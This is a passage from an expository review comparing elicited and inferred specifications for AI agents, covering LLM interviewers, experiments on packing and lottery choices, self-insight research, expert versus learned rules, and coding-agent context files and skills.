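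But the tree suits this test unusually well. Its main branches are the three categories the benchmark uses to classify needs, and it draws on descriptions from the training part of the collection that supplied the test scenarios. The researchers kept the two parts separate, so OntoAgent had not seen the answers. Still, the result shows how much a good checklist can help when a new project resembles earlier ones, and developers of a hospital agent would need a different tree. In the only trial with people, six students played the salon and ski resort roles. They rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next best chatbot, but the researchers did not report how many needs it recovered from the students.

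### Help for human interviewers

Singhal and colleagues kept human interviewers in charge and used real stakeholders, who talked about kinds of apps they used at least once a month. A language model wrote the interview script, marked topics as they were covered and suggested follow-up questions on request. The researchers compared 21 untrained interviewers who had this help with 22 trained interviewers who wrote and managed their own scripts.

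The assisted interviewers asked 3.43 follow-up questions per topic, about three times as many as the trained group, and got through more of their scripted questions (86%). But they covered 9.6 topics on average, about a third fewer than the trained group. Concrete, low-level goals made up 65% of the goals that a language model extracted from their transcripts, compared with 60% for the trained group. The assisted interviews produced more detail about fewer topics, so an interview about the refund agent could cover approvals thoroughly but leave out fraud.

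The suggested questions probably contributed little directly. Interviewers used only 28 of the 140 word for word and complained that suggestions often arrived after the conversation had moved on. They found the topic tracker more useful. The study can't separate the effects of the software from those of training, because the groups differed in both and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

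It also doesn't report what share of unstated needs the interviewers recovered, since nobody has a complete list of what a real app user wants. Studies with simulated or role-playing stakeholders can measure that share because they start from a list of needs, but a need that someone has already written down is no longer tacit. The 69% figure therefore can't be read as the share of a real manager's unspoken needs that OntoAgent would find.

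### Asking about what the model does not know

Breaux and Singhal have doubts about replacing stakeholder interviews, partly because of evidence that language models answer questions less accurately when their training text contains fewer relevant documents. A model interviewer can still probe for local knowledge it has never read about, because it doesn't have to know the answer to a question to ask it. For example, refunds fail in many shops, so a model can ask what happens when one fails without knowing how a particular shop deals with closed cards.

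A language model can also follow up on what the stakeholder mentions. With the short prompt, 44% of the questions from Korn and colleagues' chatbot went deeper into the person's earlier answers or the details of the scenario. One question was how the salon currently managed its supplies. The objection is strongest when the topic is unusual and the stakeholder gives no hint of it. A model interviewing the operators at the chemical plant might ask about instruments and alarms for an hour without the smell of oil coming up.

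The results from simulated stakeholders suggest that lack of knowledge is not the main reason models miss needs, at least for websites. Online shops are among the most familiar kinds of website, yet the seven models recovered on average only 5% of the unstated needs for them, against 27% for dashboards. The models' training data presumably also covered web design well, but they hardly ever asked about style. OntoAgent, which had a branch for style, recovered over half of the style needs. In these cases the models seem to have had enough knowledge to ask the right questions but didn't ask them. All of these experiments used common kinds of software, so they did not test whether the same holds for a particular factory or hospital.

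A chatbot also misses nonverbal cues. Korn and colleagues point out that hesitation and tone can reveal uncertainty or conflicting priorities. In a text chat, the doctor's ten-second pause before he changed the goal of his software would have looked like slow typing.

The objection is stronger when a model also supplies the answers. In *iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025), software agents play the end user and the person who installs the system, and people confirm or correct the results. A simulated clerk has no access to the fact that this shop's clerks split large refunds.

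Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the interview questions as invented people. The methods that worked better on these characters generally worked better on real participants too when the questions were about articles or email addresses, but not when they were about the ethics of stealing bread. Developers who choose an interviewing method by testing it on simulated people could therefore choose the wrong one when the specification depends on moral judgements.

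### Questions that suggest their own answers

Suppose the interviewing model asks the shop's manager, "Should the agent offer store credit when a card is closed?" She might agree because it sounds sensible. If the model had instead asked what happens now when a card is closed, she would have described the phone call. The specification would then contain a false rule and omit the real one.

Korn and colleagues saw signs of this. Their chatbot sometimes proposed features, such as appointment reminders or loyalty programmes, and this occasionally redirected the conversation. When one participant could not describe how a customer would make a booking, the chatbot wrote out the steps itself. In another interview it estimated the project's price without any basis, which could lead a real customer to drop a requirement that seemed too expensive.

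Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 changed people's judgements. In most test cases, similar shares of people answered yes after an interview and after writing a paragraph. This suggests that the interviews didn't push people in one general direction, but it can't rule out changes that cancel out, with some people moving towards yes and others towards no. The interviews were short, and many participants probably already had opinions about stealing or what they like to read. A manager who has never thought about store credit may be easier to influence.

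Tests that count recovered needs penalise an interviewer for missing requirements but not for recording false ones. Leading questions do no harm in these tests if the simulated stakeholder rejects everything outside its list. OntoAgent's checklist includes many questions of the form "Do you need this?", and a real customer may say yes to features they don't need if they give up nothing by requesting them. OntoAgent's 69% score measures recovered needs, and there is no matching figure for unwanted requirements.

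Language models can be prompted to suggest less when they interview people. LLMREI's long prompt led to more general questions, such as what the customer portal should accomplish, and reduced the share of questions that introduced new ideas from 15% to 10%. Korn and colleagues think this may suit elicitation better because it reduces the interviewer's influence. But a suggestion sometimes reminds people of a need they had forgotten. To find out whether suggestions do more good than harm, researchers would have to ask some people neutral questions and others leading ones, then compare each person's answers with what they choose in actual cases.

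## Experiments in which the same people show and state what they want

To compare inference and elicitation fairly, the same people need to supply both kinds of evidence about the same task. Otherwise, a difference between the two specifications might only reflect different groups of people. Two recent experiments meet this requirement, one with packed boxes and one with lotteries. In both, behaviour conveyed more than statements did, by a wide margin for the boxes and a narrow one for the lotteries.

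### Packing a box

Cuellar and colleagues asked 35 people to arrange red, green and blue rectangles on a screen showing a table with an open box on it. Each person first saw eight finished arrangements, which the researchers had built to obey 12 undisclosed rules. The participants then made eight arrangements of their own, following every pattern they had noticed, and described the patterns in their own words. Finally, they learned a formal language for positions and wrote the patterns in it.

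A program inferred rules from each person's eight arrangements. It began by searching about 49,000 candidate rules for those that all eight arrangements satisfied, skipping any that followed from a rule it had already found. Some rules hold in almost any arrangement, so the program next estimated how likely each one was to hold by accident. It scattered the objects at random 100 times and measured q, the share of the relevant objects that satisfied the rule. If the person's arrangements contained n relevant objects, then

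chance of satisfying the rule by accident = qⁿ.

The program kept the rule if this chance was below 0.05. Suppose each of the eight arrangements has three blue objects, so n is 24. If a randomly placed blue object satisfies the rule half the time, the chance is about 1 in 17 million, and the program keeps the rule. The chance rises to 0.29 if such an object satisfies the rule 95% of the time, and the program then drops it. The formula assumes that the objects are independent, which Cuellar and colleagues admit may be unrealistic. For example, two blue objects that touch each other both satisfy "touches another blue object".

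The 12 rules fall into four kinds, with three rules of each. The table shows the share of participants from whom each method recovered them.

| Kind of rule | Arrangements | Own words | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies entirely to one side of another | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object sits in a corner formed by other objects or walls | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
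| Objects of a given colour stay inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

On average, a person's arrangements yielded about 11 of the 12 rules, their description about 7, and their formal statement about 3. Descriptions and formal statements fell furthest short of arrangements on the rules in the last row. The program recovered one of those rules from 77% of people's arrangements, but only 3% of people included it in their description and 3% in their formal statement.

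People probably left out different rules for different reasons. The corner rule is awkward to put into words, and its formal version combines several conditions. "Keep everything in the box" is easy to say, and people presumably left it out because it seemed too obvious, just as the refund manager didn't mention looking up the order.

The researchers also had a computer produce two new arrangements for each participant, one from the inferred rules and one from the person's formal statement. Participants tended to agree that the first matched the patterns in their own arrangements and to disagree that the second did. The researchers did not test the descriptions in ordinary words this way. A person or language model that read "blue above red, green on the right" would probably put the objects in the box without being told to, so the 3% figure may exaggerate the harm of leaving that rule out.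 Other gaps would be harder to fill. For example, among participants who wrote that objects were "clustering" around a corner, some always placed the objects against the walls and others placed them only nearby.

Because the researchers supplied the patterns, the experiment tested how well people could pass on what they saw in eight pictures, not how well they could convey their own wishes. Someone who copied the pictures closely could reproduce a pattern without noticing it. The inferred specification would then contain a rule the person never intended, which would count as a success in the table. The participants had also only just learned the formal language, so their poor results with it don't show how well an experienced engineer would do.

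The table also counts only missing rules. With about 49,000 candidate rules, some coincidences could pass a 5% test and become false rules. The participants' ratings might not expose these, because an arrangement that obeys an unnecessary rule can still look right. The evidence for inference was also unusually clean, because everyone made the arrangements to show the patterns and nobody had a motive like that of the clerks who split refunds.

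### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

Ellis and Huang used participants' own preferences instead of supplied patterns. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267, after excluding people who wrote uninformative instructions or pasted in text. Each person chose 13 times between two lotteries, each a set of possible payments with their probabilities. With those choices still on display, the person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them.

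Afterwards, everyone made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's written instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly. Participants had good reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus could depend on a decision by either agent. They didn't know that the researchers would use their new choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

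| What the agent received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically significant but is only about 0.4 of a choice per person. Compared with the 65% baseline, the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. A standard economic model, which assumes a fixed attitude to risk and noisily rational choices, predicted 75% of choices when fitted to the same 13 choices. That was not significantly different from Claude's 74%, so Claude probably used most of the information that such a model could have extracted.

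Two choices were enough to match the written instructions when neither lottery in a pair was obviously better. When one lottery was clearly better, two choices raised the match rate only to 68%, because most people choose the same way in such cases. Similarly, the refund agent could learn more from two disputed refunds than from many routine ones.

To test whether the written format was the problem, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices. These instructions did significantly better than the ones the person wrote and about as well as the choices themselves. Text can therefore convey what people want, and the researchers conclude that people struggle to write it down.

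Lack of effort could partly explain the result. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546, and the gap between the agents' match rates was smaller for more patient participants. A single written instruction is also a weak form of elicitation, since people often conveyed more in Li and colleagues' short interviews than in a written paragraph. Claude's skill as a writer mattered too. The match rate was 71% when GPT-5.4 made predictions from its own instructions and 74% when it used Claude's.

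### Who gains from showing

Results differed widely between people, which the averages don't show. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (figures are rounded). Each person made only 13 test choices, so a single choice can move someone from one group to another, and some of this variation is probably due to chance.

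Ellis and Huang included questions on which people often violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both.

Each participant could have up to four such reversals in the first set of choices. Choices and instructions predicted people with no reversals about equally well. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices, so the advantage of the choices was about six points larger for people with four reversals than for people with none. Someone who always prefers the higher average payment can say so in a sentence, but a person who values certainty highly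 and cares less about small differences between long odds has more to explain and may not realise it.

People were poor judges of which method served them better. Before making their new choices, participants decided whether another agent should receive their earlier choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the option that predicted their new choices better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Their mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about the agents, since 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. A developer who lets users decide whether an agent should follow their settings or learn from their history therefore can't assume they will choose the more accurate method.

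The choices and the instructions led Claude to different predictions in 25% of cases. When Claude received both, it followed the instructions over the choices in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4's predictions conflicted in 28% of cases, and it followed the instructions in 49% of those. Ellis and Huang suggest that this difference reflects Anthropic's emphasis on written principles in training, but the two models differ in many other ways.

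In the 25% of Claude's cases where the two predictions conflicted, the choices were right about 56% of the time and the instructions about 44%. We can infer this from the choices' overall lead of three percentage points. Every question had two options, so exactly one prediction was correct in each conflict, and the whole lead must have come from those cases. Claude tended to favour the instructions, which were slightly less accurate by this measure. Developers may still want an agent to obey an explicit instruction that conflicts with a person's record, but they should decide this themselves, because otherwise the answer will depend on which model they use.

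### Whether people know what they weigh

Psychologists have long studied the closely related question of how well people know what drives their decisions. In the classic experiments, a person judges many cases that differ on several factors and then states how much weight they gave each one. Researchers estimate the weights statistically from the judgements and compare them with the stated weights. For example, a refund clerk might say that the customer's history and the reason for the refund matter equally, while the clerk's decisions depend almost entirely on the amount.

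In a 1971 review of this research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. But in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) found that many people could recognise their own fitted weights among those of others. People may therefore know more about their decisions than they can express as numbers.

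Rakow (2014) notes in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the comparison also depends on two reconstructed sets of weights. Researchers infer one set from a person's judgements and elicit the other from the person. A mismatch could mean that the person lacks insight, or that the statistical model or the question was unsuitable.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that the older studies made this kind of mistake by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes together. In their experiments, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes together. The others used shortcuts, such as basing their choice on a single attribute.

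Once the researchers allowed for these shortcuts, stated and fitted weights agreed well. The average correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accuracy, described that participant's weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants were not just inferring their weights from their own choices.

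The setting probably made it easier for participants to report how they chose. About half the participants in the studies of homes based their choices on one attribute, which is easy to report, although agreement remained high when the researchers left these people out. All the attributes appeared in a table, unlike the cues that lead a clerk to sense that a customer is dishonest, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing.

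Agreement between stated and fitted weights matters to an agent's developers mainly if it helps predict choices. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), 239 people picked homes from sets of three on two occasions, a day or two apart. Weights fitted to the first day's choices predicted 83.6% of the second day's choices, and weights people stated on the first day predicted 81.5%. Guessing would have predicted 33%.

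The stated weights benefited from the choices, which the researchers used to work out which values of each attribute a person liked best. They were also more stable across the two days, with an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the instability to people applying their preferences inconsistently, so a specification inferred from a few choices may partly reflect the day people made them.

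In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked them in which one they would rather have an AI system draft the reply. The scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Participants' choices depended mostly on effort. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no overall relationship with their choices.

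| Weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| From people's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that relying on what users say actively misleads designers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, almost a tie, which the researchers turned into weights of 40% and 30%. They also tested the behavioural weights on the same 750 choices they had derived them from, which favours those weights. Still, it is notable that participants gave urgency so much importance when it did so little to explain their choices.

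All these studies asked people to describe how they had chosen. Cash and Oppenheimer told participants not to report how important each attribute seemed to them now. Such a description is an indicative statement about how people did choose, whereas a specification needs an optative statement about how an agent should choose. A clerk who wrongly believes he treats new and returning customers alike has poor insight into his decisions, but he may still be right that an agent should treat them alike.

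### What a match with later choices measures

Ellis and Huang count an agent as successful when it does what the person later does. Judging both methods by behaviour favours the one that learns from behaviour. This standard works well as long as people choose what they want. If they regret their choices, as with the bowl of potato chips, a high match rate may only show that the agent has learned to repeat their mistakes.

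Suppose, as an extreme case, that one of the refund clerks splits 95 of every 100 large refunds and gets approval for the other 5, but tells the developers that a manager should see every large refund. The developers build one agent from his log and another from his statement, and test both on his next 100 large refunds.

| Agent | Matches what the clerk does | Matches what the clerk says should happen |
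|---|---|---|
| Built from the log: always splits | 95% | 0% |
| Built from the statement: always asks for approval | 5% | 100% |

The choice of standard decides the result before the test begins, and collecting more refunds would not change that.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) argue that many programs predict behaviour when their purpose is to serve the preferences or knowledge behind it. One of their examples is an audit of Facebook's feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. When the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from both groups about equally. A test that scored the feed against users' next clicks could reward a bias that the users didn't endorse.

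The problem extends to experts, whose decisions developers often use to train agents. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicted every diagnosis perfectly would reproduce these errors. The hospital wants the judgements the radiologist would make when rested, but the radiologist was rested for only some of the recorded diagnoses.

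This objection weakens Ellis and Huang's result more for some questions than for others. When one lottery was clearly better, the agent given choices matched people 99% of the time and the agent given instructions 95%. Few people would regret taking the better lottery, so the instructions did fall short there. The reversals are more debatable, and the agent given choices had its largest advantage among the people who reversed most often. Someone who sees that their two answers conflict might defend both, because certainty matters to them, or might want to correct one. If they would correct one, an agent that reproduced the reversal would score higher but serve them worse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ.

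Even without temptation or fatigue, people can fail to choose what they would most enjoy, because a choice based on a description is a forecast that can be wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer asked 220 people which of three songs they would most enjoy, based on descriptions of features such as tempo, length and decade, and then had them listen to all three. Excluding ties, only 40.1% gave their highest rating to the song they had picked, compared with about 33% expected from picking at random. An agent that predicted every pick perfectly would therefore have chosen the best song for only about two people in five. The researchers had deliberately used songs that earlier listeners enjoyed about equally, which made the task hard.

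Researchers could instead score both methods against what people endorse after thinking it over. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that algorithms help people reach such judgements. Reflective equilibrium is a philosopher's term for the point at which someone's general principles agree with their judgements about particular cases. In the lottery experiment, the researchers could have shown participants each case where the two agents disagreed and asked which decision they would want an agent to make. However, a considered judgement is something a person says when asked, so this standard could favour elicitation, much as scoring against later choices favours inference.

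## Experiments comparing expert-written rules with inferred ones

For some tasks, researchers can measure success without deciding whether to trust people's choices or their statements. They can check which disease a plant has, whether code contains a bug, or whether an agent's work passes a test. They can then test whether rules written by experts work better than rules a program inferred from records. Researchers began making this comparison in the era of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that gave advice by applying specialists' rules.

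### Soybean diseases

The best-known early comparison is a 1980 study by Michalski and Chilausky. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting system. It diagnosed 17 diseases from 41 features that a grower could check without special training or tools, such as the month, the rainfall and the appearance of leaf spots.

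The system had two sets of rules. One was based on plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. A learning program inferred the other from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

The experts' rules divide the signs of a disease into important and supporting ones. The program scores each sign from 0 to 1, averages each group and calculates

evidence = 0.8 × important signs + 0.2 × supporting signs.

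For powdery mildew, the important signs are a date in August or September, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface. The supporting signs are low rainfall and normal or higher temperatures. A plant with all the important signs and one of the two supporting ones scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If downy mildew scores 0.79 for the same plant, the program lists powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative, because it lists any disease within 0.2 of the top score.

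| Result on 340 cases | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease listed first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease in the list but ranked it first much less often. The pathologists evidently knew which signs mattered, and the difficulty was in weighing them against each other. Some of that difficulty may come from the formula, because Michalski and colleagues assumed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for every disease.

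Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program in the 1980 study started with background knowledge that experts had supplied. The study therefore compared a mixture of the two methods with stated rules alone.

Later researchers had trouble checking the result. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, told the maintainers of a public dataset collection that their soybean data differed from the data in the 1980 paper, and passed on an analysis by Marion Edwards, who had found contradictions in the public version. In 144 cases the plant had a normal stem but had fallen over, and in 39 cases it had no canker but the data listed a canker colour. Edwards suspected that someone had swapped "yes" and "no" in one column. Correcting the contradictions hardly changed her results.

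Edwards also applied some of the experts' rules by hand and could not reproduce the published results, even for simple rules. The rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases of that disease in the public data had above-normal rainfall. In a second dataset, which Michalski's group sent her, only 1 of 17 cases had low rainfall. The rainfall condition was either a misprint or wrong. Edwards concluded that she probably did not have the original data, so her analysis doesn't refute the study, but the public data can't confirm it.

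### Lecturers and loans

Ben-David and Mandel ran a similar comparison without giving the learning programs any expert knowledge. They asked business students to grade 100 invented lecturers from 0 to 4, based on four ratings such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The students then wrote rules explaining how they had graded. Of the 39 students who gave grades, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction. For each of these 14, the researchers trained the programs on 70% of the student's grades and tested both the programs and the student's rules on the rest.

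| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Linear regression | 0.533 |
| Learning from stored examples | 0.551 |
| Student's own rules | 1.269 |

The neural network beat the written rules for all 14 students. The rules did worse than simply giving every lecturer the average grade, which would have had an average squared error of about 0.98, since the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99.

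The experiment's conditions put the students' rules at a disadvantage. Four ratings with five possible values each allow 625 different lecturers, and the students wrote about 13 rules on average. Ben-David and Mandel note that they accepted each student's first version, whereas builders of expert systems revise their rules over a long period. A lecturer also has no objectively correct grade, so the researchers scored the rules against the students' own grades. This favours methods that learn from those grades, much as in the lottery experiment.

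A real expert system performed better. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* (Ben-David and Frank, 2009) compared an expert system with 36 learning methods, each with its default settings. The data were 390 credit ratings, each with one of ten possible values, that the system had produced for one of Israel's leading financial institutions, along with the correct ratings.

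The best learning method got 48.7% of the ratings right and the expert system 43.3%, which put it in 21st place. But none of the learning methods had a statistically significant lead. The expert system rose to third place when the researchers used kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (share correct − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance).

One simple learning method was right 47.7% of the time and had a kappa of 0.27, which implies that about 29% of its answers would have been right by chance. For the expert system, which had a kappa of 0.31, the implied figure is about 18%. A method is right by chance more often if it often predicts the most common ratings.

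The learning methods did better when the researchers treated the ratings as numbers and measured how far off each prediction was. Seven methods then significantly outperformed the expert system because their errors were smaller, though they were not right more often. Ben-David and Frank consider the first comparison more appropriate, although it ignores the order of the ratings and so counts a near miss the same as a large error.

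The study is too small to show that the two approaches are equally accurate. The margin of error on most scores was around five percentage points, so a real advantage of that size could have gone unnoticed. The study still weakens the impression from earlier work that learning always works better. Ben-David and Frank suspect that this impression is partly due to selective reporting, since organisations rarely publish their failures.

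### Written and mined rules for Java programs

The most extensive test of both expert-written and inferred rules comes from software. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues (2019) ran the tests of 200 open-source projects and monitored whether the programs followed 182 written rules and 17 inferred ones for using Java's standard library.

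The written rules came from documentation, not interviews. Other researchers had read the manuals for four widely used parts of the library and formalised sentences about what programmers must or should do. For example, the documentation calls it "imperative" to lock a certain kind of shared collection before going through its items. A program had inferred the mined rules from large traces. Whenever a project broke a rule, the researchers judged whether the code had a real problem.

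| | Written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False alarms as a share of judged violations | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that found a bug | 11 | 3 |

To find one bug, a reviewer would have to check about 6 violations of the written rules or about 48 violations of the mined rules. Each check took between 4 and 54 minutes, so finding one bug with the mined rules would take more than three hours even at the fastest pace. Some violations had the same cause. The researchers reported 95 distinct bugs to the projects' developers, who accepted 76, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to the rest.

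The gap between the false-alarm rates of the written and mined rules depends partly on which rules the researchers left out. They ignored violations of 21 written rules that they considered broken, unable to find bugs or certain to raise false alarms. Those rules accounted for about 4,700 violations in the projects' own tests. If all of these were false alarms, including them would raise the written rules' false-alarm rate in those tests to about 98%, as high as that of the mined rules. The researchers also monitored only 17 of the 223 available mined rules, setting the others aside because of various problems.

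One rule, which requires a program to check whether a collection has another item before fetching it, appeared in nearly the same form in both sets. The written version had a false alarm rate of 97.40% and the mined version 98.06%, so the rule's origin made hardly any difference. Programmers usually make this check, but skipping it is harmless when the collection is already known to have another item. Legunsen and colleagues note that this rule is the standard teaching example in research on mining and monitoring. The rule about locking collections, by contrast, revealed 19 bugs and raised only 3 false alarms.

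The people who wrote the rules could not reliably predict which ones would be useful, since even a genuine requirement can be a poor basis for an alarm. They had labelled each rule as an error, a warning or a suggestion, depending on how serious a violation was likely to be. Violations of the "error" rules were false alarms 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the "warning" rules.

Legunsen and colleagues repeated the study with 161 of the written rules on 18 larger and more actively maintained projects. The false alarm rate was 85.95%, and again 11 rules found bugs. They did not repeat it with the mined rules, so the result for those still depends on 17 rules from one miner and on four bugs. Even so, the test was more demanding than most mined rules had faced. Of the 17 earlier mining papers the researchers examined, only seven reported a false alarm rate, ranging from 0% to 73.9%, and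 only two had confirmed bugs with developers.

Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) have since used written rules to find bugs in Python programs too. In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, they monitored 1,463 projects with 73 rules and found 121 bugs. They reported 93, of which developers had confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12 when the paper appeared.

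One of these rules forbids a program from checking whether it may open a file and then opening it, because an attacker could swap the file in between. Python's documentation warns that this creates a security hole. The researchers reported four violations. Developers accepted or fixed two and rejected one, with the fourth still pending, so a project's developers may not want a rule even when it comes from official documentation.

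### Tests based on a model's guesses

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) examined how well language models write tests when no one gives them rules. One model wrote a small function from a short request, such as turning "3-5" into the list 3, 4, 5. A second model then wrote tests for the function, and the first repaired any code that failed them. The second model received either a list of rules that the researchers had written for the function, or only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and unusual cases.

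With the rules, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often. The tests based on the model's guesses also rejected 33% of the functions that were already correct, while those based on the rules rejected none. (This figure is the share of correct programs that set off an alarm, so it isn't comparable with Legunsen and colleagues' share of alarms that were false.)

The content of the rules mattered far more than their format. In one comparison, the tester caught all 30 bugs when it had the rules as a checklist, 27 when it had them as an ordinary paragraph, and 2 when it had to plan its tests without them.

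Part of this advantage was built into the experiment, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the hidden tests that decided whether the code was correct. They therefore added six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the format of book numbers. On these tasks, the tester caught every faulty function with the rules and 32% without them. The rules made no difference on tasks where the algorithm was the difficult part.

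The tester in this experiment had no records of behaviour, so it based its guesses on general knowledge and the request, which often weren't enough. For example, if a function has to display a duration of one hour, the customer may want "1h" or "1h 0m 0s", and skill at testing doesn't help a model predict which.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents often receive guidance from context files, plain-text files that describe a software project and how to work on it. Developers can write these files themselves or have the agent generate them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compared the two by giving four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written a context file.

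The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4% compared with having no file, and files that the agents generated lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). On another 300 tasks from well-known projects, generated files lowered success by 0.5%, also not a significant change. The generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% or more.

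An agent looks through the project's code before it generates a context file, so it has some evidence of how the developers work. It has no traces of people or agents attempting the tasks. The comparison therefore tests a model's summary of a project more than it tests specification mining.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. The study scored the agents only on whether their code passed its tests, not on whether it followed the project's conventions, which a specification is often meant to ensure. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit context files to requirements the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

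Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear benefit either. In 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code solved 53.3% without any guidance and 55.6% with the developers' file in its prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 58.8% without guidance and 56.9% with the file. With so few tasks, the study would probably have missed a moderate effect, since by the paper's calculation it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points.

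Khatri also examined runs that had narrowly failed. The agents usually understood what the project needed but implemented it badly, and a context file could not have corrected that. In one project, though, the file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about a quarter sooner. The developers' warning saved the agent from having to discover this slowly, but it did not affect the success rate.

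### Skills that people and models write

Guidance helps more when the agent lacks the relevant expertise. It can take the form of a skill, the current term for a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent sees each skill's name and a short description, and opens the ones it considers relevant. A skill is only partly a specification, because it combines rules about what the agent should do with advice on how to do it.

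In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. People had written the skills from their own expertise or taken them from public collections, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the solution to a task. Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, these curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. This may help explain why context files helped so little, since models already have a lot of programming knowledge. The overall gain is probably larger than it would be on randomly selected tasks, because the researchers discarded tasks on which a skill made no measurable difference.

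For three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task.

| Model | Change with people's skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The traces suggested three reasons for the losses. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some put effort into writing skills that they could have put into the task. Others followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded, and only this third problem is a fault in the rules themselves.

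Skills that a model writes unaided can improve its performance. In the *SkillAlchemy* (2026) experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.3% of the SkillsBench tasks without skills, 49.2% with skills from Anthropic's automatic skill writer and 59.5% with human-written skills. The paper's own automatic method averaged 55.8% over four combinations of models and software, 1.5 points above human-written skills. The method a model uses to write a skill can therefore make a large difference.

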